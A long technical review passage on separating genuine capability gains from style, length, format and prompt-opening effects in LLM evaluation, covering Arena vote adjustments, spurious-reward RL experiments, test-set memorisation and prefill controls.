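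The experimental model remained popular with voters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking software, includes a plain Bradley–Terry ranking based on votes from a dataset released that July. The experimental model was still ninth in that ranking, behind several newer models.

It's debatable whether tuning a model for voters is cheating, since the Arena measures what voters like. The clearer problem was that the public couldn't get the model that had earned the score. The policy of 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* addresses this. A company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ.

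The policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants under code names, and Arena privately shares the results and conversation data with them. A company may therefore choose the variant whose style voters like best, as long as it releases that one. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also favours variants that scored well by luck, so Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. For a public model, the company may also choose the system prompt, which can specify a particular style.

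Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style adjustment, so readers can see how much it matters for any model. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made plain Bradley–Terry the default for search, because style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases in votes it had begun collecting during ordinary conversations. Those voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

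### What votes alone cannot identify

The main objection to all these adjustments is that length and layout can be part of a good answer. A longer reply may contain a warning that the shorter one omits, and numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking than a paragraph. An adjustment that removes the effect of length also removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including useful content such as that warning.

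The example of V and T shows why more votes wouldn't settle this. If voters ignore length and choose only on content, and V writes at length about subjects it knows well and briefly about the rest, V might win 65% of the comparisons in which its reply is longer and 45% of the others, as in the table. Its 61% win rate would then be deserved, and the adjusted 55% would be too low. If voters are instead swayed by padding, the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. The 1,000 votes fit both accounts, as would a million votes in the same proportions. Telling the accounts apart requires examining the content of the replies, which the regression doesn't use.

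LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make a reply both longer and more likely to be correct. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the choice of model to the judge's decision, and their adjusted score is the model's effect when that path is closed. This score is well defined for comparing answers of equal length, but it measures quality only if the extra length added no value.

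Scale AI found that users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, and suggested that people may associate a wait with careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. But the reasoning causes the delay, and across the Claude models Scale AI tested, the reasoning versions beat the non-reasoning ones on difficult prompts. The adjustment may therefore attribute to the delay some votes that users cast for better answers. Scale AI also warns that something it didn't measure could explain the link between style and preference.

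The adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of style. Before April 2025, the Arena's formula had no term for tone, so adjusted scores still counted any votes a model won by being cheerful. Flattery or a confident manner could still inflate scores today. An adjusted score can therefore understate the quality of a model's content if the adjustment removes some real quality, or overstate it if some style effects go unmeasured.

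The coefficients are also averages. LMArena (2025) found them fairly stable across data from spring and summer 2025, which is reassuring about the estimates, but a stable average can still hide opposite preferences. A user planning a holiday may want a long list, while one asking whether a shop is open wants a single word, but a single length coefficient adjusts both votes in the same direction.

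An experiment can do better by deliberately changing the style. The prompts that Dubois and colleagues used partly do this by changing the length of answers from one fixed model, but asking for more detail also changes the content. RLHF runs that reward only length also change length deliberately, through training. For a cleaner test, researchers could add headings to a copy of an answer, keep the sentences the same, and show each version to voters chosen at random. Any difference in votes would then be due to the layout. LMSYS named randomised trials of length and Markdown as its next step for this reason.

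Length is harder to isolate than layout, because lengthening an answer means adding something to it. An experiment that adds repetition measures the effect of padding, while one that adds an example or a caveat also changes the content. An experimenter has to choose which kind of addition to test, whereas votes on ordinary replies mix the effects of all of them.

Voters may prefer headings because they make information easier to find, so a preference for headings isn't proof of superficial judgment, even when the content is the same. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same text with or without headings, asking them the same questions about it, and timing their answers. If headings made readers faster or more accurate, a ranking that removed the effect of headings would be less useful to those readers, even though headings aren't evidence that the model has become better at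 solving problems.

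## Training with rewards for format, length or nothing at all

Votes on finished replies can't show whether a model won because of the length of its replies or their content. Researchers have more control during training, because they choose what to reward. They can replace the full reward with one for length alone, for a boxed answer of any kind, or for nothing in particular, and see how much of the gain remains. If most of it remains, the gain alone isn't evidence that the model learned what the full reward was meant to teach.

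### A reward for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried this with RLHF, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They used three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-made preferences between conversational replies. Ordinary RLHF made replies longer with all three sets. On the general questions, the average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

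They then dropped the reward model and used

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

which is highest when a reply hits a target length, whatever it contains. Language models imitating human annotators compared each result with the fine-tuned starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Preference data | Ordinary RLHF | Length-only reward | Longest of eight replies, no further training |
|---|---|---|---|
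| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may like long replies, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight replies gave longer text than length training did (141 tokens against 118) but no improvement. The length training included a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and without this penalty the win rate on conversation fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead.

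They also grouped replies by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much of the rise in the reward model's score happened within bands. Only 2% did on the general questions, so length explains nearly all of the rise there, compared with 53% on the technical questions. Yet the length-only reward matched ordinary RLHF's win rate on the technical questions too, so two training runs can reach the same win rate after learning different things.

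According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models have tracked length since RLHF was first used on language models, and correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. But newer work has produced large preference gains without longer replies. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled Qwen3-8B's average reply from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a model judges replies to open-ended requests. A method that rescales the rewards to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Length can't explain that rise, but tone and layout could.

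### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the reasoning experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the source of the advantage formula in Wang and Heckel's control. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the responses to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the model. A reward for boxed answers therefore stops affecting the model once every response has a box.

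GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and a limit called clipping keeps token probabilities from moving too far on that batch. For each token, training maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where the ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and clip holds the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, training stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has shrunk by 20%.

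### Five rewards for the same model

*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times, changing only the reward. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The full results come from the June 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the latest version, from February 2026, repeats the 300-step gains for correct answers and random rewards.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
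|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

To reward incorrect answers, the team kept only the training problems where the base model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suspect this still helped because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning.

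The ranking of the box reward and the random reward reverses between the two columns. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by a co-author, also put the box reward ahead, with 19.8 points against 15.8 for the random reward. The size of a "format gain" measured this way depends on when training stops. After 300 steps, the model trained with the box reward scored 63.2%, slightly less than the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained base model.

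The pattern did not carry over to other model families. For OLMo2-7B, only rewarding correct answers produced a significant gain on MATH-500. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards, but spurious rewards left non-Qwen models unchanged or made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, it gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers and about 10 when rewarded for boxed answers, for incorrect answers or at random. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

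### Why random rewards can help

A random reward is unrelated to the response, so upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel. Clipping upsets that balance. It removes upward pushes once the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one passes 1.2, and downward pushes once the ratio falls below 0.8. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be a probability of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping sometimes removes downward pushes but never upward ones, and on balance the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and mostly stays between them, where the pushes cancel.

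Spurious Rewards tested whether clipping explains the steady improvement from random rewards by removing its effect in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps. With other random seeds, performance without clipping rose or fell by chance. The original paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 version's main explanation is that clipping makes random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

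Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its solutions but was right in only 21% of those, against 40% of the rest, so strengthening that habit would lower its accuracy.

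Solutions with code may have been more accurate only because the model used code on easier problems, so the team used rewards to change the use of code directly. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped other models little. When the team rewarded boxed answers only in responses without that word, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. The gain from the box reward therefore depended on the model's existing habit of writing code, so much of it was an elicitation gain.

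Code explains only part of the gains. Rewarding incorrect answers still raised the MATH-500 score when responses with Python earned nothing, perhaps because training also reduced repetition. Rewarding correct answers also produced gains under this restriction. When correct answers were rewarded without the restriction, the model's use of code rose at first, then declined as its plain-language solutions improved. The team takes this as a sign that the model was learning something it didn't learn from the spurious rewards.

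### Format rewards against correct answers and confidence

As a format control for their training on a single problem, Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B whenever the checking program could read a final answer, right or wrong. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. The format reward reproduced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and 67% of the average gain over six mathematics tests.

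The correct-answer reward kept a lead of 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. A difference in boxing can't explain this lead, since both versions boxed their answers about equally often. With the correct-answer reward, accuracy also kept rising after boxing had levelled off. The share of boxed replies reached 97.4% by step 60 and was no higher afterwards, while accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0% by step 1,860. That rise is only 21 problems out of 500, but it was similar when a language model graded the replies and accepted correct answers anywhere in them.

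Accuracy can start to improve even without a format reward. GRPO runs often include an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. With this bonus and no reward at all, the 1.5B model reached 63.4% after 20 steps, though continuing the same training drives accuracy to zero because the output becomes random. Wang, Yang and colleagues also replaced the single problem's answer with 929725, which the model had practically no chance of producing, and the score still reached 64.4%. It reached only 57.0% when they used 4, a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gives and could therefore be rewarded for.

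Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, pushed entropy the other way. Their reward is

reward = −(average entropy of the next-token probabilities)

so a response earns more when the model is more certain of each token. They compared it with a format-only reward on six instruction-tuned models and five tests, and the confidence reward came out ahead in 25 of the 30 comparisons. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

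| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 11.0 |
| Format reward | 91.3 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| Random reward | 91.0 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| Confidence reward | 91.1 | 82.3 | 27.0 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their confidence reward improves more than the format of answers, and the table supports them. But on every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained each model on the test problems, without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, the confidence reward beat the format reward by 9.9 points for a Mistral model, but the two were within a point for the other five models. The advantage may therefore come partly from training on the test problems.

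In the table, the run trained with random rewards ended within half a point of the format-only run on all five tests. Random rewards ignore format, so the small gain of the format-only run may have little to do with format.

Raising entropy and lowering it have both improved scores, in both Llama and Qwen models. This suggests that some early gains are so easy to obtain that it hardly matters whether training raises or lowers entropy. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering entropy is not enough by itself to improve performance.

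### Memorised test problems

Another possible explanation for Qwen's response to spurious rewards is that the models seem to have seen many of the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none of them and answered 2% correctly.

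If the model has already memorized the answers, random rewards need only make it confident enough to recall them and put them in a box. To test this, the same researchers generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps, such as long chains of fractions and squares, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

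These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains from random rewards. Besides being new, the other problems require long decimal calculations, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there. *Spurious Rewards* also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which recalling stored answers can't explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a model of how spurious rewards can help even on unseen problems.

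*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Better formatting or a switch to code would produce the same change, so this rule can't distinguish memorisation from those explanations.

A gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of better reasoning in Qwen2.5 models, even when the reward is for correct answers. Minerva Math, a set of 272 quantitative problems, is a better test because memory offers little help. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 1,209 problems, and it scored 32.4% on Minerva Math with the correct-answer reward and 17.6% with the format reward. This 14.8-point gap is larger than the 8.6-point gap between the same two runs on MATH-500. The model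 trained with the correct-answer reward also boxed more of its Minerva answers (99% against 89%), but at the format-only model's accuracy, the extra boxed answers would add only about two points. The model therefore seems to have learned something beyond format from the correct-answer reward.

### Training without written reasoning

Designers of prompts and rewards for reasoning models generally assume that the written reasoning produces the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 artificial tasks, such as rotating a matrix or counting bits. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then cut its reasoning short at each token and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 18 of the 40 tasks, this probability hardly changed for the trained model, so it had in effect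 settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. They also checked whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

The same model was then trained again with the answer tag placed directly after the question, which left no room for reasoning. On tasks where the original model's reasoning had scored low on both measures, the two trained versions scored within about 5 percentage points of each other on average. On the remaining tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

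On tasks of the former kind, the written reasoning was closer to a style than a method, and a developer would be wrong to credit the gain to better reasoning. The gain may still be real, since a model that learns to rotate a matrix without writing out the steps has become better at rotating matrices. Some of the gain could come from learning the required tags, which the model had not been trained to use before, but removing the reasoning doesn't measure how much.

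### A control to beat

Subtracting the result of format-only training from the result of the full reward doesn't reliably separate format from reasoning, because a format reward can change more than the format. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it also raised the share of solutions with code to 93%, and it stopped working when code earned nothing. A reward for readable answers can also teach a model to finish its solutions instead of repeating itself. For the 1.5B model trained on one problem, the subtraction would assign 29.4 points to format and 7.4 to reasoning, but the 29.4 points may include many problems that the base model had failed to solve. The other 7.4 may not be competence either, since a correct-answer reward can also make a model use its existing methods more often, just as it can favour useful openings.

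Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, splits the total gain into steps:

true − base = (random − base) + (majority − random) + (true − majority)

In Gao's simulator, training with random rewards adds almost nothing to the model's score. How much more the score rises from rewarding correct answers than from rewarding the model's own most common answer depends on the base model. When the base model's most common answer is right on 80% of problems, this extra gain is only 5% of the gain over random rewards. When it is right on 20%, rewarding the most common answer lowers the score, so the extra gain is larger than the gain over random rewards.

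For Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 steps, the Spurious Rewards figures give 21.4 + 5.7 + 2.0 = 29.1 points. The largest component is close to zero in the simulator, which has no answer boxes and no habit of writing code. Gao's warning still applies to real models, because the difference between a full reward and a control is specific to one base model. On OLMo2-7B, where only correct answers helped, the entire gain would be attributed to them by the same subtraction.

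In a summary for ICML 2026, the Spurious Rewards team recommends using spurious rewards as controls and testing several model families. The control needs the same prompts, training problems and number of steps as the full reward, and the same rule for choosing which checkpoint to report. If a new reward can't beat format-only training under those conditions, its developer has no grounds for saying that it improved reasoning. A reward that does beat the control carried useful information beyond format, but the margin doesn't measure everything the model learned from it.

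## Fixing the first words of the base model's response

A prefill sets the opening of the base model's response and leaves its weights unchanged, so researchers can see how close the base model comes to the trained model without any further training. Even a control that rewards only format, or nothing at all, changes the weights, so a critic can say that the control taught the model something.

The probability of a response is the probability of its opening times the probability of the continuation given that opening. Training can raise a score by making the model start well more often or by improving what it writes after a given start. Prefilling the opening doesn't change how the base model continues from it, so any accuracy the base model gains comes from continuations its weights already supported.

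Accuracy splits the same way. Wang and colleagues sorted 2,000 of Olmo-3-7B's ordinary responses to MATH-500 by how they began.

| Opening | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The model's overall score, 41.5%, is the sum of each share multiplied by its accuracy. Training that moved responses from the second row to the first would raise this score a great deal, even if the model got no better at continuing from either start.

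The table alone can't show that the blank line helps, because the model may write it mostly on easy problems. But forcing a blank line on every problem gave 76.6%, when it would have given less than 71.6% if easier problems were the whole explanation.

### Finding an opening without an answer key

To avoid selecting for luck on the test questions, Wang and colleagues searched on 30 problems from the MATH training set and didn't use the answers.

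1. A beam search, which extends many partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, lists 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is likely to write.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each problem after each opening, and a program extracts the final answers.
3. The researchers discard an opening if its share of responses without a readable answer is more than 10 points higher than the share with no prefill.
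4. Among the rest, they keep the opening whose answers agree most.

They measure agreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the average over the 30 problems was 1.46 with no prefill and 0.44 with the winning opening, which was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt.) For Qwen3-14B the winner was "Alright" and a comma.

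Agreement is an imperfect guide, since a model's responses can agree on a wrong answer, as when the small Qwen model diagnosed appendicitis in nearly every response. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues tested 500 two-token openings on MATH-500. The best scored 78.4%, and the one their search had picked came eighth with 77.3%. An opening chosen by agreement is much easier to defend as "reasonable" than Latin filler, because choosing it doesn't require test scores.

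### How far the base model catches up

Wang and colleagues compared each base model with a version trained from it by RLVR, without supervised fine-tuning first. They used the released RL version of Olmo and trained the Qwen version themselves. Every figure is an average over 32 responses per problem, each up to 31,744 tokens long. AMC 23 is a set of 40 problems from another American mathematics contest, and HumanEval is the set of programming problems from the Codex paper.

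| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RLVR | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

Starting the base model's response with two fixed tokens recovers 109% of the post-training gain on MATH-500 for Olmo and 99% for Qwen. On the harder AIME problems, Olmo recovers less of the gain, 49% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered only about a third of another model's AIME gain with a one-word opening.

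Qwen3-14B did catch up with the trained model on AIME, but that model was a fairly modest baseline. Wang and colleagues trained that model for 300 steps on the 7,500 MATH training problems. They report that its accuracy had levelled off by then, though training on harder problems might have produced a stronger model.

Olmo's 25-point lead over its trained version on GSM8K is also less impressive than it looks. The trained model solves 97% of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its 60.5% score probably depends more on how its responses end than on its ability to do grade-school arithmetic.

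The gains on MATH-500 come mostly from elicitation. Format is an unlikely explanation, because the answer extractor accepted an answer line, a box or a "Final answer" phrase, and bad openings led to readable but wrong answers. When the prefill was a blank line and "Answer", half of Olmo's responses were no more than five tokens long and only 17% were right. With "Okay", the model worked through the problem first. New competence is also unlikely, since the weights never changed. Even without a prefill, Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 95.4% with one. The prefill made correct solutions much more frequent but hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts.

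The wording of the opening matters less than one might expect. The blank line without "Okay" scored 76.6%, and "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%. Wang and colleagues also ran GEPA, an automatic prompt-writing method that had access to the correct answers. For Olmo it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which is a clear instruction but scored 67.0% in a single run, lower than "Okay", which contains no instruction.

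### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning makes good openings more common, as we would expect if they matter this much. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. They also gave the base and trained models identical text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was largest at the first two tokens and small afterwards, although a few later tokens could still matter even if the average difference is small.

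A more direct test had one model write the opening and the other finish the response. These are Olmo-3-7B's scores on MATH-500.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7 |

Given the trained model's opening, the base model did at least as well as the trained model itself. The second row is weaker evidence, even though the trained model seems barely able to recover from a bad opening there. The opening was everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens, so if a base model writes "Answer: 1002" before any blank line, it has already finished and the trained model takes over too late to help.

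Wang and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with the opening of every response fixed and excluded from the training objective, so that training could improve only the continuation. Before the first update, fixing the opening made Olmo-3-7B as accurate as about 100 steps of ordinary training did, and Qwen3-14B as accurate as about 50 steps did, and further training added little. If ordinary training had worked mainly by improving the continuations, most of that improvement would have remained to be made after the opening was fixed. Qwen3-4B is a partial exception, since it took 100 steps with the opening fixed to reach the accuracy it reached after 300 steps of ordinary training.

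They also produced the gain without rewarding any answers. They edited one weight matrix in the final layer so that the base model would write the chosen opening with a probability of 95% on ten training prompts. Without a prefill, the edited model was nearly as accurate as the prefilled one, and its predictions of ordinary web text hardly changed.

### Longer responses and later openings

The "Okay" opening also lengthened Olmo's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. The extra length might by itself raise accuracy, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random openings. Five were random pairs of tokens and five were a blank line followed by a random token. All ten produced longer responses than no prefill, but their scores ranged from 27.0% to 47.1%, compared with 41.5% with no prefill. A blank line followed by "marginBottom", a term from web design, produced responses averaging 11,540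 tokens and a score of 33.3%.

They also cut the stored responses off at various lengths and graded what was left. The responses that began with "Okay" were more accurate from 1,000 tokens onwards and reached the trained model's accuracy with about half as many tokens. Without a prefill, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response that began with "Okay".

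Inserting "Okay" improved accuracy only near the start of a response. Wang and colleagues added it at the start of different paragraphs in responses that were already under way. Accuracy was 38% with no insertion, 69% to 71% with "Okay" at the first or second paragraph, and 23% to 30% with it at the third to sixth. By the third paragraph, the earlier text may already contain an answer or have strayed from the problem, and the model continues from that text as well as from "Okay".

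### How "chicken" came to elicit reasoning

Olmo's training data suggests that the effect of "Okay" comes from mid-training, a stage near the end of pretraining in which the developers used a smaller mix of selected text. That mix included about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other language models, and 83% of them open with "Okay".

That is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated the mid-training. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another they made the same replacement and also changed "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. All the runs used the same starting checkpoint, data order and random seed. They covered 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the original stage, which is one reason the MATH-500 scores below are low.

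| Training mix | No prefill | Blank line, "Okay" | Blank line, "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, and "Question:" becomes "Okay," | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

One of the problems is to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. When the response had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original mix made up a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the second mix wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used the word normally elsewhere. For example, it continued "A chicken is a" with a description of a bird. The model trained on the third mix asked an unrelated question about a different equation when its response had to begin with "Okay".

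The meaning of "chicken" does not help with algebra. Every mix contained the same worked solutions, and the edits changed which words came before them. An opening can therefore elicit reasoning because reasoning followed it in the training text, and it can lose this effect when something else follows it there.

Removing "okay" from the mid-training data didn't eliminate its effect, as the second row of the table shows. The word already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had apparently learned part of the association from earlier text. The removal did lower the probability of the model writing "Okay" unprompted after a blank line, from 0.15 to about 0.0000005.

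Wang and colleagues can't explain why the score with no prefill nearly doubled across the three mixes, though the edited models did begin with a solution more often. Prefilling "Hmm" also worked unexpectedly well after training on the original mix. It scored 30.4%, about the same as "Okay", even though it opens only 13 of the traces. The model must have generalised beyond the exact words that open the traces, perhaps because "Hmm" is common inside them.

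The main effect also appeared in other settings. Repeating the renaming over the full 100 billion tokens gave "Chicken" a score of 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, the same kind of edit raised "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7% when the traces made up about 0.5% of the training tokens, and from 1.4% to 25.8% when they made up 10%.

Wang and colleagues made a similar edit for a prompt instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token mix. With no prefill, the model then scored 16.5% on MATH-500 when prompted with "Think duck duck goose", up from 6.4%, and 14.9% with "Think step by step", up from 12.2%. These scores are too low to judge how well such instructions work, but they suggest that a familiar instruction can owe some of its effect to the text that surrounded it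 in training, and not only to its meaning.

### Where openings help less

The search found nothing useful for Llama-3.1-8B. With Olmo's prompt, 94% of its MATH-500 responses had no readable answer, and the best opening tried scored 2.0%. The search method fails here because it treats a missing answer as an answer, so an opening after which the model never answers counts as perfect agreement. The filter should reject such openings, but it can't when nearly every answer is missing to begin with. The candidate with the highest agreement was the end-of-text token. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%, and each opening tried lowered that score. A better opening may exist, but Llama may also have few useful behaviors for an opening to elicit.

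Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind many of the results on random rewards, usually writes out a solution without any help. The best openings raised its score of 63.3% by only two or three points, and opening with "Okay" lowered it. The surprising gains from training this model therefore need a different explanation, such as its habit of writing code.

Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, and they warn that longer post-training may add abilities that an opening can't elicit. Their results give this some support, since two released versions of Olmo-3-7B that went through several stages of post-training scored 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH-500, while the base model scored 77.9% with its opening. Those versions used a chat template, so the comparison isn't exact, and some of the difference could still come from other ways of eliciting abilities the base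 model already had.

The Olmo and SmolLM3 base models had already been trained on reasoning traces written by other models, many with similar openings, and Wang and colleagues say that this may make the effect especially strong. By the usual definition, the gain from the opening is elicitation, because the ability was there before post-training began. But developers used to add much of this material during post-training. Moving it to an earlier stage makes post-training look more superficial without changing what the finished model had to learn.

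### What a sound prefill control needs

The base and trained models should get the same opening. With one, the base Olmo-3-32B scored 91.5% on MATH-500 and Wang and colleagues' trained version scored 92.4%. Without the opening, the trained version scored 54.3% under the prompt that asks for a boxed answer, because it had learned to work with a different prompt. Comparing that score with the base model's 91.5% would make it look as if training had lowered the score by 37 points.

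The table below gives the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with and without a shared opening. For each model, the table uses whichever of two prompts gave the trained version the higher score.

| Model | Gain without an opening | Gain with the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 32.8 | −2.6 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 43.4 | 11.6 |

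The opening accounts for most of the gain in every row, but the two models in Wang and colleagues' headline comparison have the smallest remaining gains. The trained version of Olmo-3-7B still leads the base model by 11 points on the 2024 AIME when both start with "Okay".

Changing the opening may also affect post-trained models less. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Gemma4-31B to begin its GSM8K responses with its most likely first token, then with its twentieth most likely. The base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3%, while the instruction-tuned version's stayed at about 97%. A single awkward opening can therefore lower only the base model's score, so researchers should try several openings and report both models' results for each.

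Random openings show whether any disturbance at the start would have had the same effect. Neutral openings are harder to choose. Even a blank line alone gave Olmo-3-7B nearly the whole gain, so researchers have to test whether an opening is neutral. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) used whole numbers for a similar purpose. Placing short descriptions of reasoning strategies before the question improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results, but numbers in the same place rarely helped as much, so the extra text alone couldn't explain the improvement.

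The two models also need the same token limit and number of attempts, and the limit must leave room for the checking that a good opening triggers. The comparison should also account for the responses generated to find the opening. Wang and colleagues' search used 9,600 responses per model and prompt, compared with 153,600 in a 300-step training run.

A gap that remains under these conditions still doesn't prove new competence. The search considers only openings the base model is already likely to write, so it can miss good ones that are rare. For example, "Okay" placed directly after the prompt, without a blank line, recovered almost the entire gain, but the search would never have found it because it ranked 542nd on average among Olmo's possible next tokens.

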